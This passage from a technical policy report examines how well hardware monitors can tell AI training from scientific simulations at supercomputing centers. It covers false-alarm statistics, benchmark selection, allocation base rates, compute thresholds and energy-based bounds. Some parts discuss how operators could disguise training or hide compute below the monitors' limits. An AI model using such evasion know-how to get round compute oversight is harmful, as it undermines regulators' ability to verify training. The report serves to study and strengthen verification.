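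| NERSC-10, for Perlmutter's successor | Lattice QCD, materials, genomics and cosmology workflows | DeepCAM | Several programs in one workflow, which need separate labels |
| ATS-5, for Los Alamos | LAMMPS, particle transport, electromagnetics and others | A force field | No climate model or lattice QCD |
| JUPITER, for Jülich | GROMACS, ICON, Chroma, nekRS and others | Megatron-LM, MMoCLIP, ResNet | Short runs |

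MLPerf HPC can still help measure recall. HPCwire's *MLCommons Issues MLPerf HPC Training Results for Larger Systems* (2022) reports that the Texas Advanced Computing Center ran both programs in the table on its Longhorn system.

The OLCF-6 and JUPITER benchmark suites come closest to the sampling that a false-alarm test needs. OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, designed its suite to represent the bulk of expected use, for example more than 80 percent of machine time. A detector that classified all of that work correctly could still raise false alarms on the rest, which could be up to 20 percent of the hours. The Jülich team chose the programs for the JUPITER suite by analyzing past allocations of computing time. Both suites run language-model training and simulations on the same machine, so a detector cannot score well just by recognizing the hardware.

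The ATS-5 benchmarks are useful for testing labels. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), one of them first trains a neural network to predict forces between atoms, then uses the network in LAMMPS. The tester has to label the two stages separately.

Benchmark suites share some weaknesses. The five procurement suites in the table list no seismic inversion, weather data assimilation or HPL-MxP. In the survey's collection, 88 benchmarks run on a single machine and 52 on several, and some older suites, including Rodinia and the HPC Challenge, no longer appear to be maintained. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) also notes that administrators often run benchmarks with exclusive access to the hardware. A meter on a shared building, however, would record many jobs at once.

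A benchmark may also leave out parts of a real job. The JUPITER version of Chroma, a lattice QCD program, has checkpointing switched off so that saving files does not slow the calculation. Checkpoints interrupt the program at regular intervals, and that pattern might trigger a detector. A tester should switch checkpointing back on and run the program for hours.

Public archives of telemetry provide longer recordings, but few have the right labels. The MIT Supercloud archive holds more than 2 terabytes, but Tang and colleagues labeled only about 2 gigabytes of it, all from neural-network training. They also list several archives of job records from supercomputers and commercial clusters. These may help in choosing a realistic mix of jobs, even where they lack the signals a detector uses.

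### A starting list of workloads

The list below combines common applications with deliberate look-alikes. All are non-AI work except LAMMPS with a trained force field, which is inference.

| Workload | Where to get it | Signal it stresses |
|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP, complete run | Its benchmark code | Long periods of low-precision matrix arithmetic |
| Emulated 64-bit matrix multiplication, repeated | Short test program | Heavy arithmetic alternating with memory-bound work |
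| GROMACS, 28 million atoms | JUPITER | Neighbor searches and Fourier transforms across machines |
| LAMMPS, liquid water | OLCF-6 | High power; short- and long-range forces |
| LAMMPS with a trained force field | ATS-5 | Neural-network inference at every time step |
| MILC | OLCF-6 | Frequent halo exchanges and tiny all-reduces |
| ICON, 5-kilometer grid | JUPITER | Regular time steps on 480 accelerators; large file reads |
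| M-PSDNS, turbulence | OLCF-6 | Large all-to-all exchanges |
| nekRS, fluid flow | JUPITER | Many small dense matrix multiplications |
| QMCPACK | OLCF-6 | A busy chip at moderate power |
| LSMS | Research code | Bursts of matrix arithmetic with long pauses |
| AthenaK, sized for one-second steps | Research code | Power rhythm close to the training step |
| JUQCS, 36 qubits | JUPITER | Gigabytes of network traffic per accelerator |
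| Seismic inversion | Research code | Adjoint runs, mini-batches and large gradient sums |
| 4D-Var with a physics model | Weather center | Repeated forward and adjoint runs |

JUQCS, which simulates a quantum computer, is a good test of detectors that read network counters. Its 36-qubit problem fills 1.1 terabytes of memory on 32 accelerators, and many of its operations each send half of that across the network. That is about 17 gigabytes per accelerator, slightly more than the 14 gigabytes of gradients in a 7-billion-parameter language model. JUQCS exchanges this data without adding it up, so a detector that can identify reductions should be able to distinguish it from training.

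The test should also include training on the same chips and at the same scales, for example with Megatron-LM and FORGE. At least one machine should use non-NVIDIA accelerators. OLCF already publishes reference results for its suite from Frontier, which has AMD chips.

Running 15 workloads at three scales, on two types of chip and on each of three days gives 270 recordings. These are enough to find many of a detector's weaknesses, but they cover only 15 applications, too few to establish a low false-positive rate for programs outside the list.

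### Holding out whole applications

The usual mistake when dividing recordings into training and test sets is to split them by window. Two neighboring windows from one simulation look almost the same, so a classifier trained on one will recognize the other, and the test measures how well it has memorized that simulation.

Keeping each run entirely in the training set or the test set is better than splitting it between them, but a test run may still closely resemble a training run of the same program. On undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 100 percent accurate on new runs when its training data included other runs from the same chip, and 97.6 percent accurate on workloads that were not in its training data.

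A test for a research center should therefore leave out one application at a time, including all its runs at every problem size and on every chip. The tester trains the classifier on the other applications, scores it on the one left out, and reports that application's result by name. Jain and colleagues tested Minos this way, holding out each of 11 applications in turn, so the method is practical even with a small collection.

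GROMACS and LAMMPS do similar molecular dynamics calculations, so a test that leaves only one of them out of the detector's training data may still be too easy. A stricter test leaves out every molecular dynamics program. Centers that already run one of the two programs may care more about the easier test, while a center with unusual codes needs the stricter one.

Even a careful split of the data can't make up for a narrow collection of recordings. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from 300 new recordings, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.933 when he held out one group at a time. When he applied it to separate recordings of a language model processing prompts, it flagged every window as training. He recommends testing a detector on permitted workloads left out of its training data, as well as on unfamiliar ways of hiding training.

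### How many cases a claim needs

A test with no false alarms does not show that the rate is zero. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Independent cases, no false alarms | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
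|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 18% | 20% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 65 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Rahman and Tajdari had 65 scientific runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp had 25 types of non-AI workload. Even if neither detector had raised a false alarm on this work, the tests could have shown only that the false alarm rates were below 4.6 percent and about 12 percent, respectively. The 4.6 percent limit may be too low, because Rahman and Tajdari's non-AI runs came from fewer than 20 workloads, not all of them scientific. If ten were scientific, a test with no false alarms would show only that the rate for a new scientific program was below 26 percent.

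What counts as a case depends on the claim. A center that wants to know the false alarm rate for its current programs can test all the major ones and count each separate run as a case. If the claim covers programs that nobody has tested, each application counts as one case, even if it is GROMACS run a thousand times. Supporting a claimed rate of 0.1 percent would then take about 3,000 different applications. Testing all 180 or so benchmarks in the 2025 survey with no false alarms would show only that the rate was below about 1.7 percent, and some of those benchmarks are too similar to count separately.

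Any false alarm raises the limit: the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one false alarm and 6.3 with two. A claim of 0.1 percent therefore needs about 4,700 cases if one of them is a false alarm. Testers should plan for the extra cases, because even a detector with a true rate of 0.05 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a false alarm.

The same rule applies to alarms over time. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms while a language model wrote text for 0.475 hours, so the upper limit is 3 ÷ 0.475 = 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day. To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm a day, a tester would need three days of varied work without a false alarm.

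### Why overlapping windows don't count as independent

Rahman and Tajdari's main result covers 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs, or about 19 per run. Neighboring windows share half their data, and windows from the same run are not independent even when they don't overlap.

A standard correction estimates how many independent cases the windows are worth:

effective cases = number of windows ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

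Here m is the number of windows per run, and r is the correlation between the detector's errors on windows from the same run. If each of 65 runs has 19 windows, there are 1,235 windows. The table covers the case where the detector raises no false alarms on any of them.

| Correlation within a run | Effective cases | Upper limit (3/n) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,235 | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | about 124 | 2.4% |
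| 1 | 65 | 4.6% |

Counting every window instead of every run would make the reported limit 19 times lower. A test with no false alarms can't be used to estimate r, because there are no errors to correlate, so the cautious choice is to count each run once.

When a test produces false alarms, a block bootstrap can account for the correlation between windows. Kimpson repeatedly draws random blocks of 12 consecutive windows from a recording and recalculates the result each time. When there are three or more runs, he draws whole runs instead. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. But if no window is a false alarm, every draw gives zero and the spread wrongly indicates no uncertainty, so the tester has to use the 3/n rule instead.

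### Faults that lower the measured rate

A reader can often tell from the workload names alone that a test is made of toy programs. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI list, for example, includes "sort," "transpose" and "matrix multiplication," which are single operations rather than applications. A tester can check how much this matters by comparing the error rate for a Fourier transform with the rate for M-PSDNS, which spends much of its time on Fourier transforms but also does other work.

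Counting idle time makes the false-alarm rate look lower because an idle chip is easy to recognize. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 95 percent of that time. The upper limit is about 0.5 alarms an hour over all 8.8 hours, compared with 6.3 for the hours spent writing text, which Kimpson reports separately. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 34 of the 185 non-AI runs were idle. If the detector had flagged six of the 185, none of them idle, the rate would be 3.2 percent overall and 4.0 percent without the idle runs. Testers should leave idle chips out of the main rate.

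Testing on only one type of chip can hide errors that appear on other types. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, so their results don't show how much two chips of the same model differ. Even in a test with several chips, the type of work can still be mixed up with the type of equipment, as it might be in the ATLAHS recordings. A simple check is a table with a row for each chip and a column for each label, where every chip should have examples of both training and other work.

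Setting a detector's threshold on the test recordings can hide its false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp's power-dip rule, for example, added false alarms only on held-out recordings, although the threshold barely changed (from 0.40 to 0.38 in one version). A false-alarm rate that is exactly zero, or exactly the developer's target, is a reason to check which recordings were used to set the threshold.

Choosing the best of several detectors on the test data has a similar effect, though not always a large one. Rahman and Tajdari compared four types of classifier this way, and the top two differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so choosing between them can't have changed the result much. The safest arrangement is for someone outside the development team to keep a group of applications secret, then run the finished detector on them once.

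## How many legitimate projects a rule would flag

The number of research projects a detector will flag depends on its error rate and on how many projects train models, how many do other work, and how many are large enough for the rule to apply. A regulator can estimate these three counts from the summary and time allocation that the US Department of Energy publishes for each project in its main supercomputing program.

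### How much supercomputer time goes to AI

The program, INCITE, awards 60 percent of the available time on Frontier at Oak Ridge, and on Aurora and the smaller Polaris at Argonne. According to OLCF, INCITE chose 75 projects for 2026 from 143 proposals for a total of more than 141 million node-hours. A node-hour is one node running for one hour.

The project fact sheets from INCITE (2026) list about 67 million node-hours on Frontier and Aurora. The table sorts the projects by the work their summaries describe.

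| Work described | Projects | Share of projects | Node-hours (millions) | Share of node-hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainly training a large model | 8 | 11% | 7.7 | 11% |
| Simulation, plus training a model | 12 | 16% | 10.3 | 15% |
| Simulation with some other use of AI | 5 | 7% | 3.2 | 5% |
| No AI in the project's own work | 50 | 67% | 45.8 | 68% |

Sorting the projects takes some judgment, because the summaries are short and rarely show how a team divides its time between simulation and training. Still, the gap is clearly large, since a third of the projects use AI but only eight exist mainly to train large models.

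Many of the other projects that use AI spend most of their effort on simulation. For example, a team led by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory will train a neural network to predict turbulence in fusion devices, but it plans to run more than a million simulations to produce the training data. Another team studies hearing with molecular dynamics and uses AlphaFold only to predict some of the protein structures. A regulator who used the share of projects that use AI as the base rate for a rule about large training runs would set it three times too high.

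The eight training projects include a 100-billion-parameter model of veterans' health records, further training of a 400-billion-parameter language model on biological networks, and models for genomes, materials and turbulence. The largest is AuroraGPT, Argonne's project to build scientific language models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters. It received 3 million node-hours on Aurora, 39 percent of the eight projects' total time on the two large machines.

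The base rate differs between machines. The eight projects have 17 percent of INCITE's node-hours on Aurora but 7 percent on Frontier. The rate can also change quickly from year to year. AuroraGPT had 770,000 node-hours on Aurora in 2025, according to INCITE (2025). If its 2026 allocation had stayed at that level, the eight projects' combined share of both machines would be about 8 percent instead of 11.

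An annual share can also hide large changes within the year. Aurora has 10,624 nodes, so AuroraGPT could use its whole allocation in about 12 days if it ran on all of them. A power meter would then record almost nothing but training on those days, and mostly simulation for much of the rest of the year.

AI's share of machine time is likely to grow. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects with awards in the first year of the Genesis Mission, a program for using AI in science. The total does not show what share of machine time these projects use or how many of them train large models.

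A second program, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), receives 10 to 30 percent of each machine's time, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. In 2025 it awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, as reported in insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) hosted 25 of the projects.

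For 2026–27, the DOE Office of Science's ALCC *Call for Proposals* offers an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, plus 1.25 million on Perlmutter's GPU nodes. ALCC accepts simulation, AI and data analysis projects, so its total allocation doesn't show how much computing time goes to AI.

### Why shares of jobs give a different answer

Job counts can give a very different base rate from node-hours. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared machine learning with other work on Lisa, a Dutch national cluster, using records from 2021 and 2022.

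| Measure | Machine learning | Other work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jobs submitted | 9% | 91% |
| Total running time | 17% | 83% |
| Energy used | 39% | 61% |

Machine-learning jobs ran longer on average than other jobs (2.7 hours compared with 0.8) and used GPUs, which draw a lot of power. So an error rate per job must be paired with the 9 percent figure, and an error rate per hour of running time with the 17 percent figure. Combining a per-window error rate with a share of energy would be meaningless.

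The base rate also depends on which nodes the detector monitors. Only 51 of Lisa's 338 nodes had GPUs, and Chu and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the jobs on those nodes were machine learning. A detector that reads GPU counters would not register most of the cluster's other work, so machine learning would make up at least 90 percent of its cases instead of 9 percent. Every node on Frontier and Aurora has accelerators, and simulations use them too.

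The Dutch figures include inference as well as training, so training's share must be lower than the table's figures for machine learning. The cluster is also old and small. It had 198 GPUs, all models sold for desktop computers, and no machine-learning job used more than eight nodes. Its records are more useful for showing how the choice of unit changes the base rate than for estimating training's share at a large center today.

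### From base rate to precision

Rahman and Tajdari measured 98.9 percent recall and a 3.06 percent false-positive rate. The section "What error rates have been measured" describes the limits of these figures for scientific work. The table applies both rates to 1,000 cases at three base rates.

| Base rate | Training cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 495 | 15 | 97% |
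| 10% | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 25% |

When the base rate of AI training falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the number of simulations falsely flagged barely changes. Precision falls because there is much less training to find.

Odds make the calculation easier to repeat for other sites:

odds of training after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

For these rates, recall divided by the false-positive rate is about 32. At a base rate of 10 percent, the odds are 1 to 9 before a flag and 32 to 9 after it, which is a precision of 78 percent. Precision drops below 50 percent when the base rate is under about 3 percent.

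If the error rates applied equally to every node-hour, the INCITE shares would give a precision of 87 percent on Aurora and 71 percent on Frontier. Precision would be higher on Aurora only because training projects have a larger share of the node-hours there.

The same correction applies to the detector's scores. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that each window comes from training. Its precision in their tests was 97.4 percent, which implies that about 54 percent of the windows came from training. If a score of 90 percent was accurate for that mixture, the same signal would indicate only a 46 percent chance of training at a site with a base rate of 10 percent, and a 7 percent chance at a site with a base rate of 1 percent. A regulator who sets a cutoff at 90 percent should first adjust the scores for the site's base rate.

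### From windows to jobs and projects

These calculations assume that a rate measured on 30-second windows applies to a whole job or project. The actual rate for a job or project could be higher or lower.

If one flagged window were enough to flag a job, the false-alarm rate for hour-long simulations could be about 3 percent if all the errors came from a few programs that the detector always misreads, or almost 100 percent if the errors fell at random. A rule that required most of a job's windows to look like training would remove nearly all the random errors but would still flag the programs that the detector consistently misreads. The regulator therefore needs a measured false-alarm rate for the rule it will use to flag jobs.

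The same problem arises when a project runs many jobs. If each job independently had a 3.06 percent chance of a false alarm, a project with 50 jobs would have a 79 percent chance of at least one. Jobs in the same project often run the same program, so false alarms on them are unlikely to be independent. But a team that uses several programs at several scales gives the detector more opportunities to make a mistake.

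A meter that monitors a whole building also gets many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1 percent rate per five-minute window, the expected number per day without any training is:

288 windows × 0.01 = 2.9 false alarms

That is about 1,050 false alarms a year at one facility. The expected number is the same whether or not the windows are independent, though correlated errors would come in clusters. The regulator would also have to work out which of the many jobs in the building caused each alarm. The day-long test described in "Power draw: profiles and rhythms that resemble training" can reduce repeated alarms, but not those from a simulation with a steady, training-like rhythm.

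Checking jobs one at a time can produce even more alarms. Lisa received an average of 4,522 jobs a day that were not machine learning. A 3.06 percent false-positive rate per job would mean 138 false alarms a day if the detector covered all of them. But half of these jobs ran for 24 seconds or less, so they would have ended before completing a 30-second window. A minimum running time would remove them without any classifier, and a filter based on computation can remove many more.

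### Filtering by size

Seferis and Fist propose a filter for cloud providers based on total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between nodes. It classifies a job as training if the customer declares it as training or if all three reach their thresholds. If only one or two do, the job is "potentially training," and the regulator may inspect it. If none do, the filter clears the job.

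For a rule at 10^26 operations, they suggest a threshold of 10^24 for each job, since a developer might split a large run into smaller ones. They set the speed threshold low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is roughly 10^18 operations a second.

This filter would not work well by itself at a research center. Supercomputers have fast networks, so many simulations that use more than one node could reach the bandwidth threshold and be labeled "potentially training." A large enough simulation could reach all three thresholds and be labeled training, because the filter does not check for a neural network. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect only a few cloud providers and AI companies to be involved. That reasoning does not apply to a center where most large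 jobs are simulations.

Size is more useful as an additional requirement. The regulator would inspect a project only if the detector flagged it and it could have performed enough operations to matter. Applying the size requirement means converting node-hours into operations.

Each Frontier node has four AMD MI250X accelerators, rated at about 3.83 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. One million node-hours at that speed comes to:

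10^6 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 3.83 × 10^14 = 5.5 × 10^24 operations

Each Aurora node has six Intel accelerators, rated at about 8.4 × 10^14 operations a second apiece. Actual training is well below these peak speeds, so the table also uses 40 percent of peak.

| | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---:|---:|
| One million node-hours at peak | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| One million node-hours at 40% of peak | 2.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
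| Node-hours to reach 10^23 at 40% | 45,000 | 14,000 |
| Node-hours to reach 10^25 at 40% | 4.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Node-hours to reach 10^26 at 40% | 45 million | 14 million |

At 40 percent of peak, a million node-hours on Frontier is 22 times a threshold of 10^23 operations, about 20 percent of a threshold of 10^25, and about 2 percent of one at 10^26. The same allocation on Aurora is 72 times the 10^23 threshold, about 75 percent of the 10^25 threshold, and 7 percent of the 10^26 threshold.

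At the speeds Frontier and Aurora reached in the HPL-MxP benchmark, a million node-hours is about 4.4 × 10^24 operations on either machine. Those speeds are 79 percent of peak on Frontier but only 24 percent on Aurora, so the 40 percent assumption may be too high for Aurora.

The estimates are deliberately high for simulations because they assume 16-bit arithmetic. OLCF gives Frontier's peak 64-bit speed as 2 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a million node-hours is about 7.7 × 10^23 operations, and most simulations run at only a small fraction of peak speed. A monitor that can count 64-bit operations could therefore place many simulations below the threshold, but one that has only chip-hour data could not.

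Some simulations run as fast as training. A University of Southern California team in the 2026 INCITE program simulated the interaction of light and matter at 1.87 × 10^18 operations a second on 60,000 of Aurora's GPUs. An Oak Ridge team reached 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second while training a turbulence model on 32,768 of Frontier's GPUs. At those speeds, the simulation would reach 10^23 operations in about 15 hours and the training run in about 25. An observer could not tell from speed or total operations which one was training.

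### How many projects could reach each threshold

The next table applies the conversion to all 75 INCITE projects and adds up each project's time on Frontier, Aurora and Polaris. The Polaris figures are based on four NVIDIA A100s per node, each with a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Threshold | Projects above it at 40% of peak | Projects above it at peak |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^23 | 75 | 75 |
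| 10^25 | 4 | 25 |
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 |

Every INCITE project could exceed 10^23 operations, including the smallest, a study of bubbles in turbulent flow with 64,000 node-hours on Polaris. A size filter at that level would therefore exempt none of these projects, though it would still exempt small university clusters. Lisa's largest machine-learning jobs, for instance, used at most 32 GPUs. Even if all 32 were the faster of Lisa's two GPU models and ran at peak speed, they would have needed about nine months to reach 10^23 operations.

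At 40 percent of peak, four projects exceed 10^25 operations. Only AuroraGPT is a training project; the others simulate supernovae, quarks, and atomic nuclei. AuroraGPT's allocation comes to about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on 9 trillion tokens. If the team split it among several smaller models, they might all stay below the threshold.

Assuming that chips run at peak instead of 40 percent of peak raises the number of projects above 10^25 from 4 to 25. As with Evo 2, a regulator who assumes peak use can wrongly place a project above a threshold. Starting with the peak estimate is safer if developers might be hiding something, but most of the extra projects it flags will be legitimate.

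None of the projects comes near 10^26 operations. AuroraGPT's allocation would be only 54 percent of that even if every chip ran at peak. The 2027 awards will probably be similar in size. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* lists expected awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on Frontier and Aurora, though some may be larger. At 40 percent of peak, 2 million node-hours is 4.4 × 10^24 operations on Frontier and 1.4 × 10^25 on Aurora.

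These counts treat all of a project's jobs as a single training run. That exaggerates the size of most projects, since scientists usually run many separate simulations, but it prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by splitting up a run. Combining jobs across a larger group can make the filter useless. Seferis and Fist would add up all the possible training jobs of one cloud customer. If a regulator treated Argonne as one customer, the laboratory's INCITE time on Aurora would come to about 2.1 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak, which exceeds the highest threshold.

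Newer machines will also change how many projects a rule flags. NVIDIA's B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. On a machine with four B200s per node, a million node-hours at 40 percent of peak would be 1.3 × 10^25 operations. An ordinary allocation could then cross a threshold of 10^25 without any change in the science. Centers may award fewer node-hours on faster machines, so the regulator should recalculate the filter for each new system.

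### How many projects the detector would flag wrongly

INCITE supports 75 projects a year and ALCC supports 56, for a total of 131. ALCC projects received an average of about 680,000 node-hours, so most could probably exceed 10^23 operations, although some use nodes without GPUs. If ALCC projects exceed 10^25 operations at the same rate as INCITE projects, about seven of the 131 would do so. Reaching 10^26 would take about 14 million node-hours on Aurora at 40 percent of peak, which is nearly all the time ALCC is offering there for 2026–27, so probably none of the projects exceeds that threshold.

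The number of wrongly flagged projects is:

projects above the threshold × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate per project

The table uses four false-positive rates. The lowest, 1 percent, is a target that a developer might set. The second, 3.06 percent, applies Rahman and Tajdari's rate per window to whole projects. The third, 25 percent, is as high as the rate on scientific windows could be given their pooled result. The last, 79 percent, is the rate for a project with 50 jobs and independent errors.

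| Threshold | Base rate | 1% false positives | 3.06% | 25% | 79% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^23 (131 projects) | 1% | 1.3 | 4.0 | 32 | 102 |
| | 10% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 29 | 93 |
| | 50% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 16 | 52 |
| 10^25 (about 7 projects) | 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| | 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| | 50% | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 10^26 (probably none) | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are expected numbers per year for two US programs. A rule that covered ten times as many similar projects would produce ten times as many false alarms.

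The table leaves out legitimate projects that the detector correctly flags as AI training. If 11 percent of the 131 projects mainly train large models, as in INCITE, about 14 do, and the detector would flag nearly all of them. At a 3.06 percent false-positive rate, these projects would outnumber the wrongly flagged simulations by almost four to one. A more accurate detector would still flag them, and the regulator would still have to decide which of their models the rule covers. The group would be larger if the detector also flagged simulation projects that train a model as part of their work.

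The number of projects wrongly flagged depends most on the compute threshold. Raising it from 10^23 to 10^25 cuts the number by about 95 percent at any given error rate, and at 10^26 there are probably no projects left to flag. If the threshold is low, the false-positive rate per project matters most, since it can change the result from about one project a year to about 100. This rate is the least certain input, because nobody has measured it on production simulations. The base rate has much less effect, since even an increase from 1 to 50 percent only halves the number of wrongly flagged projects. It matters more to inspectors, because it determines how many of their investigations involve training.

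## Checking that a job declared as a simulation is one

False alarms waste research groups' time, so a regulator will probably want to give scientific computing some leeway. It could, for example, raise the alarm threshold at research centers or accept small gaps in their records. But any such leeway could also allow undeclared AI training to go unnoticed.

If a regulator let a tenth of each project's node-hours go unexplained, to allow for crashed jobs and tests, a project with 2 million node-hours on Aurora could leave 200,000 unexplained. At 40 percent of peak speed, those hours are enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. That is 14 times a threshold of 10^23, so the tolerance would undermine a rule at that level. It is about a seventh of a threshold of 10^25, but seven such projects together could reach it.

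Disguising training can also lower the detection rate, but Kimpson and colleagues note in their work on data-center power that it usually makes training slower, less efficient at learning, or both. A verifier who wants to be lenient with simulations without missing training needs some evidence that a declared simulation is genuine.

### Comparing a chip with recordings of declared work

A signature check needs only recordings of the declared work, not the examples of training that a classifier needs. Scher and Thiergart proposed giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can confirm what is running while they record the chip's signals. Afterwards, the inspectors would need only the signals. An operator hiding training would have to make its signals match one of the recordings, which should be harder than making them look unlike training.

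Kimpson tested the idea on one NVIDIA H200 with a current probe. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts and writing text, plus time when the chip was idle. The check works as follows:

1. Cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculate 25 features of each, adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's.
2. Fit an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that split the windows at random values of random features. A window unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
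3. Score separate recordings of declared work, and set the threshold so that 5 percent of their windows exceed it.
4. Monitor the chip, and raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of mostly idle declared work.

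### Simulations that nobody has recorded

Kimpson also ran undeclared non-AI programs, including matrix multiplication and loops limited by memory speed. The signature check was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, while a training classifier raised no alarm in the full 0.95 hours. The signature check's alarms were correct because the programs were undeclared, but it would presumably also raise an alarm for a legitimate simulation missing from its recordings.

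These were short test programs, so the result does not give an alarm rate for real scientific codes. The comparison also favors the classifier, which had been trained on examples of similar non-AI programs. The classifier might raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar climate model.

The score does not show whether an alarm comes from a simulation or from training. In Kimpson's data, training and non-AI programs both scored between 0.66 and 0.71, above the threshold of 0.629. Raising the threshold enough to let unrecorded simulations through would also let training through.

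One of Kimpson's experiments shows this danger. He fitted the model only to recordings of text generation, and it raised an almost continuous alarm whenever the chip was idle. He then included idle recordings when setting the threshold, but not when fitting the model. This raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786 and stopped the idle alarms, but the monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, and the verifier could not have detected this failure from the monitor's behavior on declared work.

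Recording the missing work and refitting the model is safer than raising the threshold. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the check flagged every window of it. When he included it, the check flagged 1 window of 170, although he tested it on the same recording he had used for the fit. He also recommends running a known training job from time to time to confirm that the monitor responds. The working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17 percent. A monitor can pass this test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

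Using a classifier instead would avoid recording every program, but retraining one on disguised examples can make it flag legitimate work. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier flagged 2.4 percent of declared prompt-reading windows before such retraining and all of them afterward.

### How much a research center would have to record

Scher and Thiergart expect the signature check to suit data centers that mostly run inference on a few popular models. A research center runs many more kinds of work. In September 2026, 848 users from 107 projects ran about 1.8 million job steps on the UK's national supercomputer, according to ARCHER2's *Current System Load*. The center's records list the software as "Unknown" for 16.2 percent of node-hours, across 428 users and 80 projects. Jobs running just one program, LAMMPS, used from 1 to 131,072 processor cores. These figures are for conventional processors,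 but a center with accelerators could easily have as much variety.

The recording itself would take little machine time. Kimpson's recordings of language-model work lasted about 15 minutes each. At that length, recording 40 programs at three sizes on three different days would take about 90 hours. The recordings need to be spread over several days because signals drift between sessions.

Keeping the recordings up to date would be harder. Inspectors need access to the code again whenever a new type of job has its own signature, and nobody has measured how much a scientist can change a simulation before it needs a new recording. Kimpson had to record prompt reading and text writing separately even though the same model did both. A simulation might likewise need separate recordings for its setup, main calculation and analysis. If a group updated its code every month and waited two weeks each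 time for inspectors to witness a new recording, it would spend nearly half the year waiting.

### Why energy cannot confirm a simulation

A verifier could use a power meter to check whether a job uses more energy than the declared simulation should need. That need is difficult to estimate because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100. Most of this range came from the number format, but even 16-bit operations varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

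Suppose an operator declares 10^18 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. They could need anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 megajoules, so the verifier has to accept any reading in that range. If the true figure is 1.10, the remaining 1.09 megajoules could power about 2 × 10^18 hidden operations in 8-bit arithmetic, at 0.51 picojoules each. The general limit also includes overhead, the power a chip draws apart from its calculations:

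hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, it can total at most 1.16 times the operations the chip could perform in the declared format if it ran at full speed throughout. This figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones. In a test, the researchers hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

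More information lowers the bound. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it, except that the third replaces the second.

| What the verifier knows | Bound on hidden work, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---:|
| Energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work from re-running it, but not the chip's clock speed | About 1 |
| Energy cost from re-running it, and the clock speed | 0.34 |
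| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| Overhead is that of a chip already in use | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work is therefore not enough to reach 0.059, and it hardly helps without knowing the clock speed. The clock speed matters because it affects the chip's voltage, and so the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method a verifier could deploy today to observe it. The 0.34 figure also depends on the verifier's chips closely matching the operator's, and rises to about 0.54 with a larger mismatch.

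Even if the lowest bound applied to each of 1,000 A100s, the operator could hide about 1.4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, enough to train a sizable model.

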